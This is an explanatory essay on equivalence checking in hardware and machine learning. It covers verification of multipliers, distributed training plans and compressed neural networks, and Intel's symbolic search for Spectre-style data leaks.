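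This works because synthesis mostly makes local changes and leaves many intermediate results in place. The tool can match wires that hold carries without identifying them as carries.

### Multipliers and moved registers

Equivalence checking is much harder when two circuits have few intermediate results in common. Two multipliers, for example, can add up their partial products in different orders, which gives them different intermediate sums. *ReVEAL* (2025) presents a tool that infers from an optimised multiplier's netlist which known designs it uses to generate the partial products, add them up and do the final addition. The tool then picks a verified multiplier with the same designs and width from a library, and runs an ordinary equivalence check between the two.

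A neural network guides the guess, but a wrong guess can't produce a false proof because every circuit in the library is a correct multiplier. The tool can recover structure that optimisation has obscured because designers choose from a short list of known ways to build a multiplier. Nobody has a similar list of what training might produce in a neural network's layers.

Engineers often move a circuit's registers to shorten the slowest path between them. This rearrangement, called retiming, causes a different problem. Suppose one circuit stores inputs x and y in registers p and q, then combines them with an AND gate, while another combines x and y first and stores the result in a single register r. With matching starting values, both circuits produce the same output on every tick, but their registers no longer pair up. A tool must find that r always equals p AND q, and finding such relations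 in a large circuit can be as hard as finding an invariant.

### From PyTorch to gates

People usually describe a neural network in a library such as PyTorch, not in RTL. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended equivalence checking to such descriptions. The tool translates a PyTorch description and a netlist into a common intermediate language, joins them in a miter and passes the result to a SAT or SMT solver.

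They tested it on a basic operation in neural networks, the dot product, for two vectors with two 8-bit integers each:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The solver proved that the netlist matches the PyTorch version with an 8-bit output, but found a difference with a 32-bit output. The difference came from how the hardware design extended signed numbers to more bits during the calculation. It couldn't affect an 8-bit output because the lowest 8 bits of a sum or product depend only on the lowest 8 bits of the inputs.

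The tool can also compare very different methods if the problem is small enough. It proved that a simple sorting program in C++ and a sorting circuit with a different algorithm always put eight numbers in the same order. But the largest neural network computation that Zhu and colleagues report is the dot product, with four input numbers, and a single neuron in a large model may add up thousands of products. They designed the tool for arithmetic and treat circuits that mainly handle control as out of scope.

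### A matrix product on two devices

Software for large models also often exists in a simple version and a fast one. People write the model as if it will run on one enormously powerful device, and a framework splits the work across thousands of processors. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) reports 79 bugs specific to this splitting, found in the records of three training frameworks. Such bugs can be expensive, since training Llama 3 took, by the paper's estimate, about three months on up to 16,000 processors and cost about $100 million.

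Most of the work consists of multiplying matrices. Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). To share the multiplication between two devices, a framework can give each device one column of A and the matching row of B:

| | Column of A | Row of B | Rows of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Device 1** | (1, 3) | (5, 6) | (5, 6) and (15, 18) |
| **Device 2** | (2, 4) | (7, 8) | (14, 16) and (28, 32) |
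| **Sum** | | | (19, 22) and (43, 50) |

The sum is the correct product AB. In general, if A₁ and A₂ are the two parts of A, and B₁ and B₂ the matching parts of B, then

AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

The devices exchange their results and add them up in a step called all-reduce. If a programmer forgets this step, device 1 carries on with (5, 6) and (15, 18). The matrix has the right shape, so nothing crashes, and training continues with the wrong numbers. The same happens if the framework adds up results from the wrong group of devices.

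### Proving a whole training plan

TrainVerify treats the single-device version of the model as the specification and compares it with the execution plan, which lists every operation in one round of training and the device that performs it. The plan includes the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and the adjustments themselves. The tool replaces all the numbers with symbols and uses an SMT solver to prove that both versions give the same results for every input.

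One proof for a whole model would be too large, so the tool cuts both versions into stages. The framework records how it divided each matrix and whether to copy, join or add the pieces to rebuild it. Wherever such a record exists, the tool can match a matrix in the simple version with its pieces in the split one. These matches mark the boundaries between stages, as matched registers do in a chip. For each stage, the tool proves that matching inputs produce matching outputs, and the proof for the previous stage guarantees that the inputs match.

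The matrices may have millions of entries, but the same formula produces every entry of a matrix product, so TrainVerify checks much smaller matrices. But they can't be too small. If A had only one column, each entry of the product would be a single multiplication, and the check would miss any mistake in the addition. The tool calculates the smallest sizes that keep every type of operation, and Lu and colleagues give a proof that the results extend to full-sized matrices.

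They verified a plan for Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters on 8,192 processors, in 8 hours. A plan for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 processors, took 9 hours. They also recreated 14 real bugs in a smaller model, and the tool caught each within a minute. In nnScaler, the framework they were using, they found example code that could split a text across devices without splitting the information about word positions, so each device treated its piece as the beginning of a text.

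The guarantee has several gaps. It doesn't cover the low-level programs (kernels) that carry out each operation, or the software that sends data between devices. Lu and colleagues also rewrote 40 operations by hand in a form the solver can handle, and the proof depends on those versions being correct. To save time, engineers sometimes split a model in a way that slightly changes the result. DeepSeek-V3, for example, often restricts which devices a piece of text can go to. Users can tell TrainVerify to replace such shortcuts with the exact calculation, but the proof then covers the exact calculation rather than the one that runs.

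### Why the size of the model matters so little

DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. TrainVerify can handle a model this large because it treats the weights as symbols and only has to show that two ways of organising the arithmetic agree for any weights. Competition verifiers have to analyse what one particular set of weights does. Lu and colleagues found that widening the matrices barely changed TrainVerify's verification time.

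For the same reason, the proof can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one. It holds equally for the random weights at the start of training, a model that gives helpful answers and a model trained to write insecure code. It shows that the devices, if they follow the plan, carry out the computation graph that people designed. Whether that graph behaves well with its trained weights is a separate problem, which the proof doesn't make any easier.

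### Rewriting with e-graphs

SMT solvers are slow at reasoning about products of unknown numbers. Another approach is to rewrite one expression step by step until it matches the other, as people do in algebra. The order of the steps can matter. In (x × 2) / 2, a program might first replace x × 2 with a shift of the binary digits. The replacement is correct, but the rule that cancels the two 2s then no longer applies.

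An e-graph is a data structure that groups equal expressions together. It avoids this problem by keeping every version of an expression. When a rewrite rule applies, the program adds the new form to the group.

For the two small circuits above, an e-graph starts with a AND (b OR c) in one group and (a AND b) OR (a AND c) in another. The rule

p AND (q OR r) = (p AND q) OR (p AND r)

matches the first expression, so the program adds the rewritten form to its group. This form is already in the second group, so the two groups merge, and the program has proved the circuits equivalent. For the matrix product on two devices, the rule is AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂. If both versions of a model then apply the same operation to the product, the results of that operation also merge, without another rule.

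*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a tool that uses e-graphs, and tests it on two of Amazon's frameworks. Scalify checks a model layer by layer and reuses its results for identical layers. It verified Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor.

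Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues report 8 hours for a model of the same size. The tasks also differ, since Scalify checked a plan for running the model on 32 processor cores, while TrainVerify checked one for training it on thousands of processors. Scalify is probably still much faster, but the published times don't show by how much.

The tool caught 17 of 19 known bugs that the researchers recreated, and found five new ones. Several involved the layout of matrices. Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the next operation needs three rows of two numbers. Swapping rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), while refilling the new shape in order gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Both have the right shape, so using one in place of the other doesn't crash the program.

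Scalify's guarantee depends on about 25 general rules written by hand. If the rules are right, the tool never approves a faulty plan, but it may fail to approve a correct one if no rule connects the two versions.

### Two libraries for the same model

Hand-written rules work less well when different people wrote the two versions. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains reference implementations of many language models, and the vLLM library contains faster ones for serving users. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares implementations from the two libraries and derives most of the rules automatically.

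Emerge runs both implementations on the same inputs and looks for intermediate results that agree. In GPT-2, for example, it finds that one library stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. It then finds that an operation called "addmm" in one library gives the same result as one called "linear" in the other, and proposes a general rule:

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

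Emerge checks each proposed rule before using it in an e-graph. This resembles SAT sweeping, which also uses simulation to suggest matches, but SAT sweeping proves every match and Emerge can't always do that. Many of the fastest operations are kernels that combine several steps, and Emerge has no precise description of what happens inside them, so it tests rules about these kernels on random inputs. It does the same for some ordinary operations with complicated arithmetic, including the "linear" rule above.

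Zhan and colleagues compared five complete models, with up to 12 billion parameters, in at most six minutes each. The comparisons used 86 rules, counting repeats. An SMT solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 only passed random tests. Many of those 22 concern attention, so the overall result for these models is not a proof. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule turn out to be wrong, but this is limited reassurance, because the rounding bug in the Pentium 4's multiplier would have passed almost any number of random tests.

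Emerge also checks only the parts of a program that its inputs reach. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs, and two of the three it missed were in branches that the inputs never triggered. But it found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. Some of the faster versions of attention in both libraries silently ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how attention scores are scaled. vLLM had also left out an adjustment that an early Qwen model needs for long texts.

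### Rounding and tolerance

A netlist must match its RTL in every bit, including the way it rounds. Software for large models seldom meets that standard, because floating-point addition depends on the order of the steps. In the common 64-bit format, numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so there is no way to store 10¹⁶ − 1. Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three numbers:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1
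10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

Splitting a sum across devices changes the order of the additions, so even a correct split usually changes the result slightly. TrainVerify avoids this problem by treating all numbers as exact. Its proof shows that the two formulas agree before any rounding, so it can't rule out errors caused by rounding.

These errors can be serious. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training setup that used a correct formula for adjusting the weights but stored them in a 16-bit format called bf16. In this format, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. The learning rate was 0.000005, so most adjustments were too small to register, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values.

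To compare two programs as they actually run, engineers must choose a tolerance. If it is too strict, correct programs fail, and if it is too loose, bugs get through. Emerge by default treats values as a possible match if they agree to within about 0.01. Plumbline, a system for checking training software at Amazon, measures the normal variation first. For each part of the model, it calculates

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

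Here g is the list of adjustments from one training step, g_ref is the same list from a trusted implementation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list as a vector. The system also measures how much s varies between two identical runs, and how much it changes when the trusted implementation uses 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. A part fails if s is more than four times the larger of these two values.

The error was at most 3.44 times normal variation without a known defect and at least 4.35 times in the steps that failed because of one, a narrow gap around a limit of 4. The second figure covers only steps that failed, so it doesn't show how many defects were too small to fail the check.

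### Errors that the loss doesn't reveal

Engineers usually monitor training by checking that the loss keeps falling. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems when they checked three training frameworks with five recent models in September and October 2026. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without an error message and the loss still fell. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that also passed Plumbline's own checks for stable training.

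When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts. The matrices are square, so their shape didn't change. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but training then reduced it as usual. The framework also left the end-of-reply token out of the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model never learned from its training data when to stop. A third framework bug summed adjustments across eight devices after they had already been summed, making some eight times too large.

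TrainVerify is designed to catch the last of these, which makes the split version differ from the single-device one. It couldn't catch the swapped matrices, because its proofs hold for any weights, including wrongly loaded ones. Wen and colleagues point out that two settings of the same framework can also share a fault in the code for a new model, so comparing them won't reveal it. Where possible, they instead compare the framework with the model's official release.

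Plumbline runs tests rather than proofs, but many of its tests can be exact. Saving and reloading a model should reproduce every bit, as should converting it to another format and back. For the conversion test, the system runs one training step with the learning rate set to zero, so any change in the weights indicates a conversion mistake. Compressing a model changes its weights on purpose, so a company that does this must first decide how much the new model's behaviour may differ from the old one's.

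## Compressed networks: proving that a smaller network behaves like the original

Companies often compress a network so that it runs on a phone, a car's computer or fewer processors. They quantise its weights, or prune it by deleting connections or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. Then they usually measure the smaller network's accuracy on test inputs, which may not include the rare inputs for which the two networks give different outputs.

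The original network can serve as a reference model. Nobody can write down the right scores for every possible image of a digit, but engineers can require the compressed network to give nearly the same scores as the original. TrainVerify's proofs don't help here because they hold for any weights, while a proof about compression has to deal with two particular sets of weights.

### Two ways to be equivalent

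A compressed network almost never matches the original exactly, so engineers need a weaker goal. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define the two usual ones for networks f and f′ and a region X of inputs:

- **ε-equivalence:** ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X
- **Top-1 equivalence:** f and f′ give the highest score to the same answer for every x in X

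Neither ε-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other. Suppose the original gives "7" a score of 5.00 and "1" a score of 4.96, while the copy gives them 4.97 and 4.99. No score has changed by more than 0.03, but the answer has changed from 7 to 1. Conversely, a copy that doubles every score always gives the same answer, although its scores may be far from the original's. ε-equivalence suits a network that outputs a steering angle, and top-1 equivalence suits one that chooses between categories.

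In the worst case, proving either one for ReLU networks is as hard as verifying a single network.

### Tracking the difference

An ordinary verifier can fail to prove that two networks behave alike, even when they are identical. The most straightforward way to use one is to build a miter from the two networks, with a final layer that subtracts one output from the other, and have the verifier try to show that the difference stays small. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tried this with two identical copies of one network. One leading verifier ran for several hours without finding a proof, and another could not have found one in any amount of time. The researchers' own tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second.

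Bounding each network separately can overestimate how much their outputs differ. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(1.03x), compression rounds the weight to 1, and x lies between −1 and 1. Separate interval bounds put the original neuron's activation between 0 and 1.03 and the compressed neuron's between 0 and 1. From these intervals alone, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1.03, because the intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

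Differential verification calculates bounds on the difference itself. Before the ReLU, the difference is 1.03x − x = 0.03x. If x is negative, both neurons output 0. If x is positive, the difference is still 0.03x. It therefore lies between 0 and 0.03. (ReluDiff's rule for this case doesn't split the range of x and is tight on only one side. The paper mentions a tighter version of the rule, which gives −0.03 to 0.03.)

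The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight. If the original has activation n and weight w, and the copy has n′ and w′, then

wn − w′n′ = w′(n − n′) + (w − w′)n

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by changing this layer's weights. Suppose compression rounds the next weight from 2.04 to 2. The difference is then at most 2 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 1.03 = 0.1012. Bounding each network separately would show only that the difference is between −2 and 2.1012.

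### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks after cutting their weights from 32 bits to 16. It proved 745 of 842 problems, while neither of the other two tools proved more than 413. On a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons, it proved all 100 problems in which every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, taking 78 seconds in total. The other tools proved none of these, even with 30 minutes for each. But on a classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100. The tolerance was also loose enough for compression to reverse a close decision, because a digit's score could change by up to 1 in networks whose scores typically run from −10 to 10.

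When a ReLU may be on or off, ReluDiff often keeps only a fixed range for the difference after it. *NeuroDiff* (2020) instead keeps linear formulas, which capture more of how the difference depends on the input. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes another tool, for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

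Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, writes each value as a sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If a = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ and b = 2 + 0.5e₁, then a − b is 0.1e₂, which can't exceed 0.1. The set of values that such sums describe is a zonotope, and VeryDiff calculates one for each network and a third for the difference. Teuber and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN on ε-equivalence for pruned networks, allowing two minutes per problem:

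| Networks | Problems | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons each | 306 | 150 proofs, 153 counterexamples | 121 proofs, 150 counterexamples |
| Digit classifier, 200 neurons | 701 | 352 proofs, 62 counterexamples | 175 proofs, 110 counterexamples |

The comparison puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it normally uses a graphics processor and here it had a single processor thread. Switching off difference tracking in VeryDiff itself is a fairer test of the idea. This cut the number of proofs for the digit classifier from 352 to 23, but for ACAS Xu only from 150 to 149. ACAS Xu has just five inputs, so a verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting the input ranges, which soon becomes impractical with the digit classifier's 784 pixels.

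*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same technique to compare a network with itself on two different inputs.

### Agreement where the original is confident

Tracking the difference doesn't help with top-1 equivalence. In the digit tests, it reduced the number of proofs from 895 to 885 because of the extra computation. Suppose a verifier has shown that compression changes the gap between any two scores by at most 0.2. The compressed network must then give the same answer as the original wherever the original's top score leads by more than 0.2. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the lead is only 0.001, and the bound can't rule out a different answer for those.

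Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same answer only where the original's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers usually calculate confidence with a formula called softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. If the top answer has a share of at least δ, its score leads every other by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For a confidence of 90%, this is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the verifier only has to show that compression can't eliminate a lead of 2.2.

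This goal can also cover much larger regions than a small neighbourhood of one image. The researchers tried it on networks that classify particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which must be small to keep up with the experiment. They pruned networks with 40 to 160 hidden neurons each, then trained them a little further. Of 1,600 problems, VeryDiff proved 77 and found counterexamples to 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. The many counterexamples are unsurprising, since pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 50%.

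### Reusing the original's proof

Engineers who have proved a property of the original network may want to know whether it still holds after compression. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) checks this by reusing parts of the original proof instead of comparing the two networks' outputs.

A verifier that splits ReLUs into on and off cases generates many combinations that can't produce a counterexample. Suppose it finds that no counterexample exists when neuron A is off, B is off and C is on. MUC-G4 removes these conditions one at a time and checks whether the rest still rule out a counterexample. If "A is off" is enough by itself, the verifier can discard every combination in which A is off. A set of conditions that rules out a counterexample only when all of them are kept is called a minimal unsat core. For the compressed network, MUC-G4 first checks whether each core from the original network still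 rules out a counterexample, and searches again only where one doesn't.

| | Quantised networks | Pruned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks tested | 45 ACAS Xu networks, 300 neurons each | 8 digit classifiers, 20 to 200 neurons each |
| Cores that survived compression | At least 90% in every case | At least 80% in 47% of cases, at most 20% in 17% |
| Average speed-up | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unsolved problems that it solved | 34% | 19% |

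Quantisation preserves more of the proof, probably because it changes every weight slightly, while pruning removes some connections altogether. The kind of network may also account for part of the gap, since Li and Li tested quantisation only on ACAS Xu and pruning only on digits. They give running times only as fractions of the time limit. The speed-ups are relative to a basic solver they wrote themselves, and they concede that its overall performance may not be satisfactory. For three of the pruned problems, reusing the old proof made the search much slower.

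### Guarantees for most inputs

ε-equivalence can't be proved if the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε on even one input, however unlikely that input is. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires only that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region.

SimCert tracks the difference between the networks, as NeuroDiff does, to get formulas that bound it from below and above. It then treats the input as random and calculates how often these formulas can go beyond ε. An older method uses only the range of each formula, but SimCert also uses the variance, which tends to be small because compressed networks mostly stay close to the original.

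In the researchers' example, a single input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The older method guarantees that the difference is within 0.5 for 13.9% of values of x, and SimCert guarantees it for 23.6%. Both figures are very cautious, because the formulas show that the difference is within 0.5 for at least 78% of values. The upper formula never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56. This direct calculation is much harder with thousands of inputs.

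The largest network Li and colleagues tested classifies small photographs and has five layers of 2,048 neurons. They let thirty pixels vary in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 5% pruning, a worst-case method guaranteed that the outputs of the original and pruned networks would differ by at most 0.075 as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.310. SimCert raised this limit to 0.372 by allowing exceptions for 0.01% of inputs. At the other pruning levels, it raised the limit by 9% to 19%. Li and colleagues report these limits, but no running times or success rates.

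The guarantee assumes that inputs vary independently and at random. But neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, and an attacker would search for inputs that the guarantee does not cover.

That network has about 23 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 350 times as many. Li and colleagues also leave transformers to future work. So these tools can't prove that the quantised language model in Taalas's chip behaves like the original. Rounding may also invalidate these tools' proofs. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence tool has a principled argument that its proofs remain valid in floating-point arithmetic, so they left out an earlier set of tests on quantised networks.

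### Why neuron 17 has to match neuron 17

All the tools that track differences subtract each neuron's value in one network from its counterpart's value in the other. Compression makes the neurons easy to match because it starts from the original's weights and leaves the neurons in order. If pruning deletes neuron 17, SimCert puts a neuron that always outputs 0 in its place, so neuron 18 in the smaller network still lines up with neuron 18 in the original.

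But a network's function doesn't depend on the order of its neurons. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
y = h₁ + 3h₂

Swapping the neurons, along with their outgoing weights, gives

h₁ = ReLU(−x)
h₂ = ReLU(x)
y = 3h₁ + h₂

The two networks give the same output for every x. But if x lies between −1 and 1 and a tool pairs the neurons by number, the values in each pair can differ by up to 1 in either direction, and their outgoing weights differ by 2. With these ranges, the rule for the next layer gives a possible output difference of −6 to 6. Tracking differences between the wrong neurons therefore gives a wider range than bounding the two networks separately, which gives −4 to 4.

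Neurons can also change scale. ReLU(10x) equals 10 × ReLU(x), so the first network could just as well compute

y = 0.1 × ReLU(10x) + 3 × ReLU(−x)

The first neuron's activation is now ten times as large, but the output hasn't changed.

Two networks trained separately start from different random weights, so neuron 17 in one need not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, too many to try one by one. An engineer could instead run both networks on the same inputs and pair the neurons that behave most alike, much as equivalence checkers look for matching wires in two circuits. That could work if the networks differed only in how their neurons were ordered and scaled. But training may have split the computation among the neurons differently in each network, in which case no neuron in the second does what neuron 17 does in the first.

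Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on new examples. It starts from the original's weights, so the pairing holds at first. Teuber and colleagues pruned up to 51% of the weights in digit classifiers and retrained the networks to recover their accuracy. Tracking the difference still raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 106 to 484, out of 3,200 problems. But the advantage shrank as the weights moved further apart, and it was smaller in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two. Fine-tuning is also usually meant to change some behaviour, so engineers would first have to say which inputs the change should not affect.

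In distillation, a new and usually smaller network learns to imitate the original's outputs. Its layers may have different sizes, and its neurons have no natural counterparts in the original. The same is true of a network retrained from scratch. Engineers can still state either kind of equivalence for such a pair, and an ordinary verifier can try to prove it with a miter, but it can't use the shortcut that makes the proofs above practical.

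### Inheriting the original's faults

Engineers can use a proof of equivalence to extend a guarantee about the original network to the compressed one. For example, if they have proved that an output of the original never exceeds 1.4, and that compression changes it by at most 0.1, then the compressed network's output never exceeds 1.5.

A compressed network that provably behaves like the original also keeps the original's faults. Teuber and colleagues explicitly treat the original network as trustworthy, including its confidence. If the original is 95% sure that a photograph of a 7 shows a 1, a copy that meets their 90% standard must also answer 1. Bak and Tran found encounters in which the ACAS Xu prototype networks steer an aircraft into a collision. A compressed version proven to give the same advisory for every input would steer the aircraft into the same collisions.

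## Spectre and Meltdown: chips that met their specification and were still insecure

A design that faithfully copies a reference model inherits the model's faults. A design can also meet its whole specification and still be unsafe if the specification leaves something out. In January 2018, researchers announced two weaknesses of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in processors that companies had been selling for years. Meltdown mostly affected Intel chips, while Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Both let a program infer data it was not allowed to read, such as another program's passwords, even though the processors computed correct results.

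### Right answers, revealing delays

Modern processors save time by working ahead. When a program can continue in two ways and the choice depends on data that hasn't arrived yet, the processor guesses which way the program will go and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it throws away the results and goes back. The program never sees those results, so its answers are still correct.

But the discarded work leaves traces. For example, it may have brought data into the processor's fast memory, so that a later step finishes sooner. If the work involved a secret, the traces can depend on that secret. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains that a hostile program can observe such effects, especially through timing, and deduce the secret with high probability.

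Suppose an operation always returns the right answer but takes 100 clock ticks if a secret bit is 0 and 120 if it is 1. Anyone who times the operation can learn the bit, even though the answer doesn't reveal it.

A processor's manual specifies what each instruction computes but mostly leaves open how long it takes, so that companies can sell faster chips that run old programs. Intel's theorem about the execution cluster also left out timing. Measuring coverage wouldn't have exposed the leaks either. Random tests constantly cause wrong predictions in a processor, so a coverage list could easily have recorded the leaky situations as reached. The tests would still have passed, because they only compared the processor's results with the expected ones.

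No single run can show such a leak, because there is nothing wrong with taking 120 ticks. The fault appears only when someone compares two runs that differ in nothing but the secret. The missing requirement was roughly this:

same public data ⟹ same results and same timing, whatever the secret data

In Meltdown, the specification also left part of the result open. Bar Kama and Kaivola suggest that the specification of an instruction that reads memory probably has two cases. If the read is allowed, the result is the value stored at the requested address. Otherwise the program gets an error, and the result can be anything, including the secret value stored there. The processor could briefly pass that value on to later steps before it dealt with the error.

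Engineers had a good reason to leave the result of a failed read unspecified. Reads fail for many reasons, and often the data never arrives, so no real chip could return the stored value every time. But they could have required a harmless value. Bar Kama and Kaivola quote other researchers who found that replacing the data of a failed instruction with a dummy value is enough to block Meltdown-type leaks in hardware.

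### Checking where data comes from

After Spectre and Meltdown, Bar Kama and Kaivola searched the execution cluster of a new Core processor for data leaks. They couldn't simply require that secrets stay inside, because the cluster has no information about which data is secret. The same wires may carry part of a password on one tick and part of a picture on the next. So for each micro-operation they treated all data as secret except the operation's own inputs, and required that

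result = g(inputs) for some function g

Intel's correctness theorem has the same form, but it required the engineers to specify which function the operation should compute. Here any function is acceptable, so an adder that always returned 9 for 2 + 3 would pass.

If engineers have specified an operation completely and proved it correct, it meets this requirement. Leaks can occur only where the specification does not define part of the result, for example after a division by zero.

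One of Bar Kama and Kaivola's examples is an operation that combines two 8-bit numbers with OR in a circuit built for 16 bits. The specification says nothing about the upper eight bits of the result. To save power, the chip stops the clock for the upper half of the circuit, so a register there keeps whatever the previous operation left in it. Intel's symbolic simulator, which can put names on wires instead of numbers, shows what happens:

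| | Upper eight bits of the result | Lower eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Anything | a OR b |
| First simulation | X (unknown) | a OR b |
| Second simulation, with a name on the old register | Src1@23 | a OR b |

The name Src1@23 stands for the value on the wires called Src1 at time 23. It isn't one of the operation's inputs, so its appearance in the result reveals a possible leak. In an ordinary simulation, the upper bits might be 10110010, and nobody could tell where they came from. The usual languages for writing hardware checks can't express the requirement because they describe the values on wires, while this check examines the names in a formula.

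If only expected names appear in the formula, the result can't depend on anything else. An unexpected name doesn't prove there is a leak, because a formula can contain a name that doesn't affect its result. For example, (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND a) contains s but always equals a. The simulation also allows states the real chip can never reach. So the engineers traced each suspicious name or X back through the circuit to see whether the leak could really happen.

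About 2,000 of the cluster's micro-operations write to the outputs that Bar Kama and Kaivola chose to study. Of these, 10.6% had a wholly or partly undefined result, and 2.2%, or about 44 operations, failed the check. According to the slides for their talk, the results of the other 8.4% were undefined but provably contained only expected data.

The engineers confirmed the first leak in less than a month. After six to eight weeks they had found several previously unknown leak mechanisms. In one, a storage element kept an operation's result after its clock stopped, and a later operation with no defined result passed the old value to the output. The engineers could reproduce these leaks in ordinary simulation, but the leaks had never caused a test to fail there because the tests ignored undefined bits. Intel dealt with the leaks before the processor went on sale.

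The safest repair is to make the operation write zeros to the undefined bits, which gives it an ordinary specification that engineers can prove it meets. Another is to run the clock for one more tick to clear the old data. Both repairs can increase power use or chip area. Engineers can also ensure that the microcode never uses the operation in a way that attackers could exploit, but a later change to the microcode might undo this.

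The search was quick because Intel already had a simulation set up for every micro-operation, a record of which wires carry its inputs on which tick, and consistent names. Bar Kama and Kaivola say the method also works without all this infrastructure, but somebody still has to know which names to expect. The simulation must also include the power-saving features. Engineers often switch these off early in a project for simplicity, and when they are off, old data doesn't linger in the registers.

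The check covers which data reaches the outputs but not when, so it couldn't have found a leak through timing alone. Bar Kama and Kaivola argue that engineers should stop a secret from spreading as early as possible, because nobody can foresee every way to exploit it once it has spread.

### Unexpected influences in a network

Activations have names too, such as "layer 12, neuron 407", and a program could list everything that influences each one. In a dense network the list would be almost useless, because nearly every input influences every output and nobody has decided which influences are legitimate.

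The check makes more sense where people did decide which inputs may affect an output. In a transformer that generates text, designers block each position from using later ones. Software that serves a language model often processes requests from many users at once, and each reply should depend only on that user's own text and the random numbers drawn for that reply. This second requirement is almost exactly Intel's. An engineer can check it on the computation graph without knowing what the weights do or what a good reply would be.

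### What people can require without knowing the right answer

Most of what people want from a network is harder to state. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who study AI verification, wrote that tasks such as recognising objects can be hard, if not impossible, to specify formally. Nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", but people can still state some properties that a good pedestrian detector should have.

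One is robustness to small changes in the input. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a network can't learn this from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data. Robustness also can't hold everywhere. If someone gradually turns a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 1, a working classifier has to change its answer somewhere between two nearly identical pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version that accepts changes of answer close to the boundary between two answers.

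Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output. A bank might require that a higher income never reduces an applicant's credit score, without knowing what the score should be. Suppose a network calculates the score from income x as

y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x − 3)

The score rises to 2 when x is 1, then falls to 1 when x is 2. A verifier can find the fault by calculating the slope for each combination of on and off neurons. The slope is 2 with only the first neuron on and 2 − 3 = −1 with both on. Designers can also prevent such faults by allowing only positive weights on every path from income to the score. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the score can't fall as income rises. However, this restriction prevents the network from representing some useful functions.

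People can also state how the outputs for related inputs should compare. If someone mirrors a photograph of a road, a steering network should turn by the same angle in the opposite direction:

angle(mirror(x)) = −angle(x)

An engineer can test this on millions of photographs without knowing the correct angle for any of them. To prove it, a verifier joins two copies of the network, much as an equivalence checker joins two circuits.

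A function f is independent of an input s if f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for any two values s and s′. The simplest way to guarantee this is to leave s out, but other inputs may contain the same information. A bank can remove ethnicity from its data and still have postcodes, which often reveal it. Intel had less of this problem, because its engineers only had to separate one operation's data from another's.

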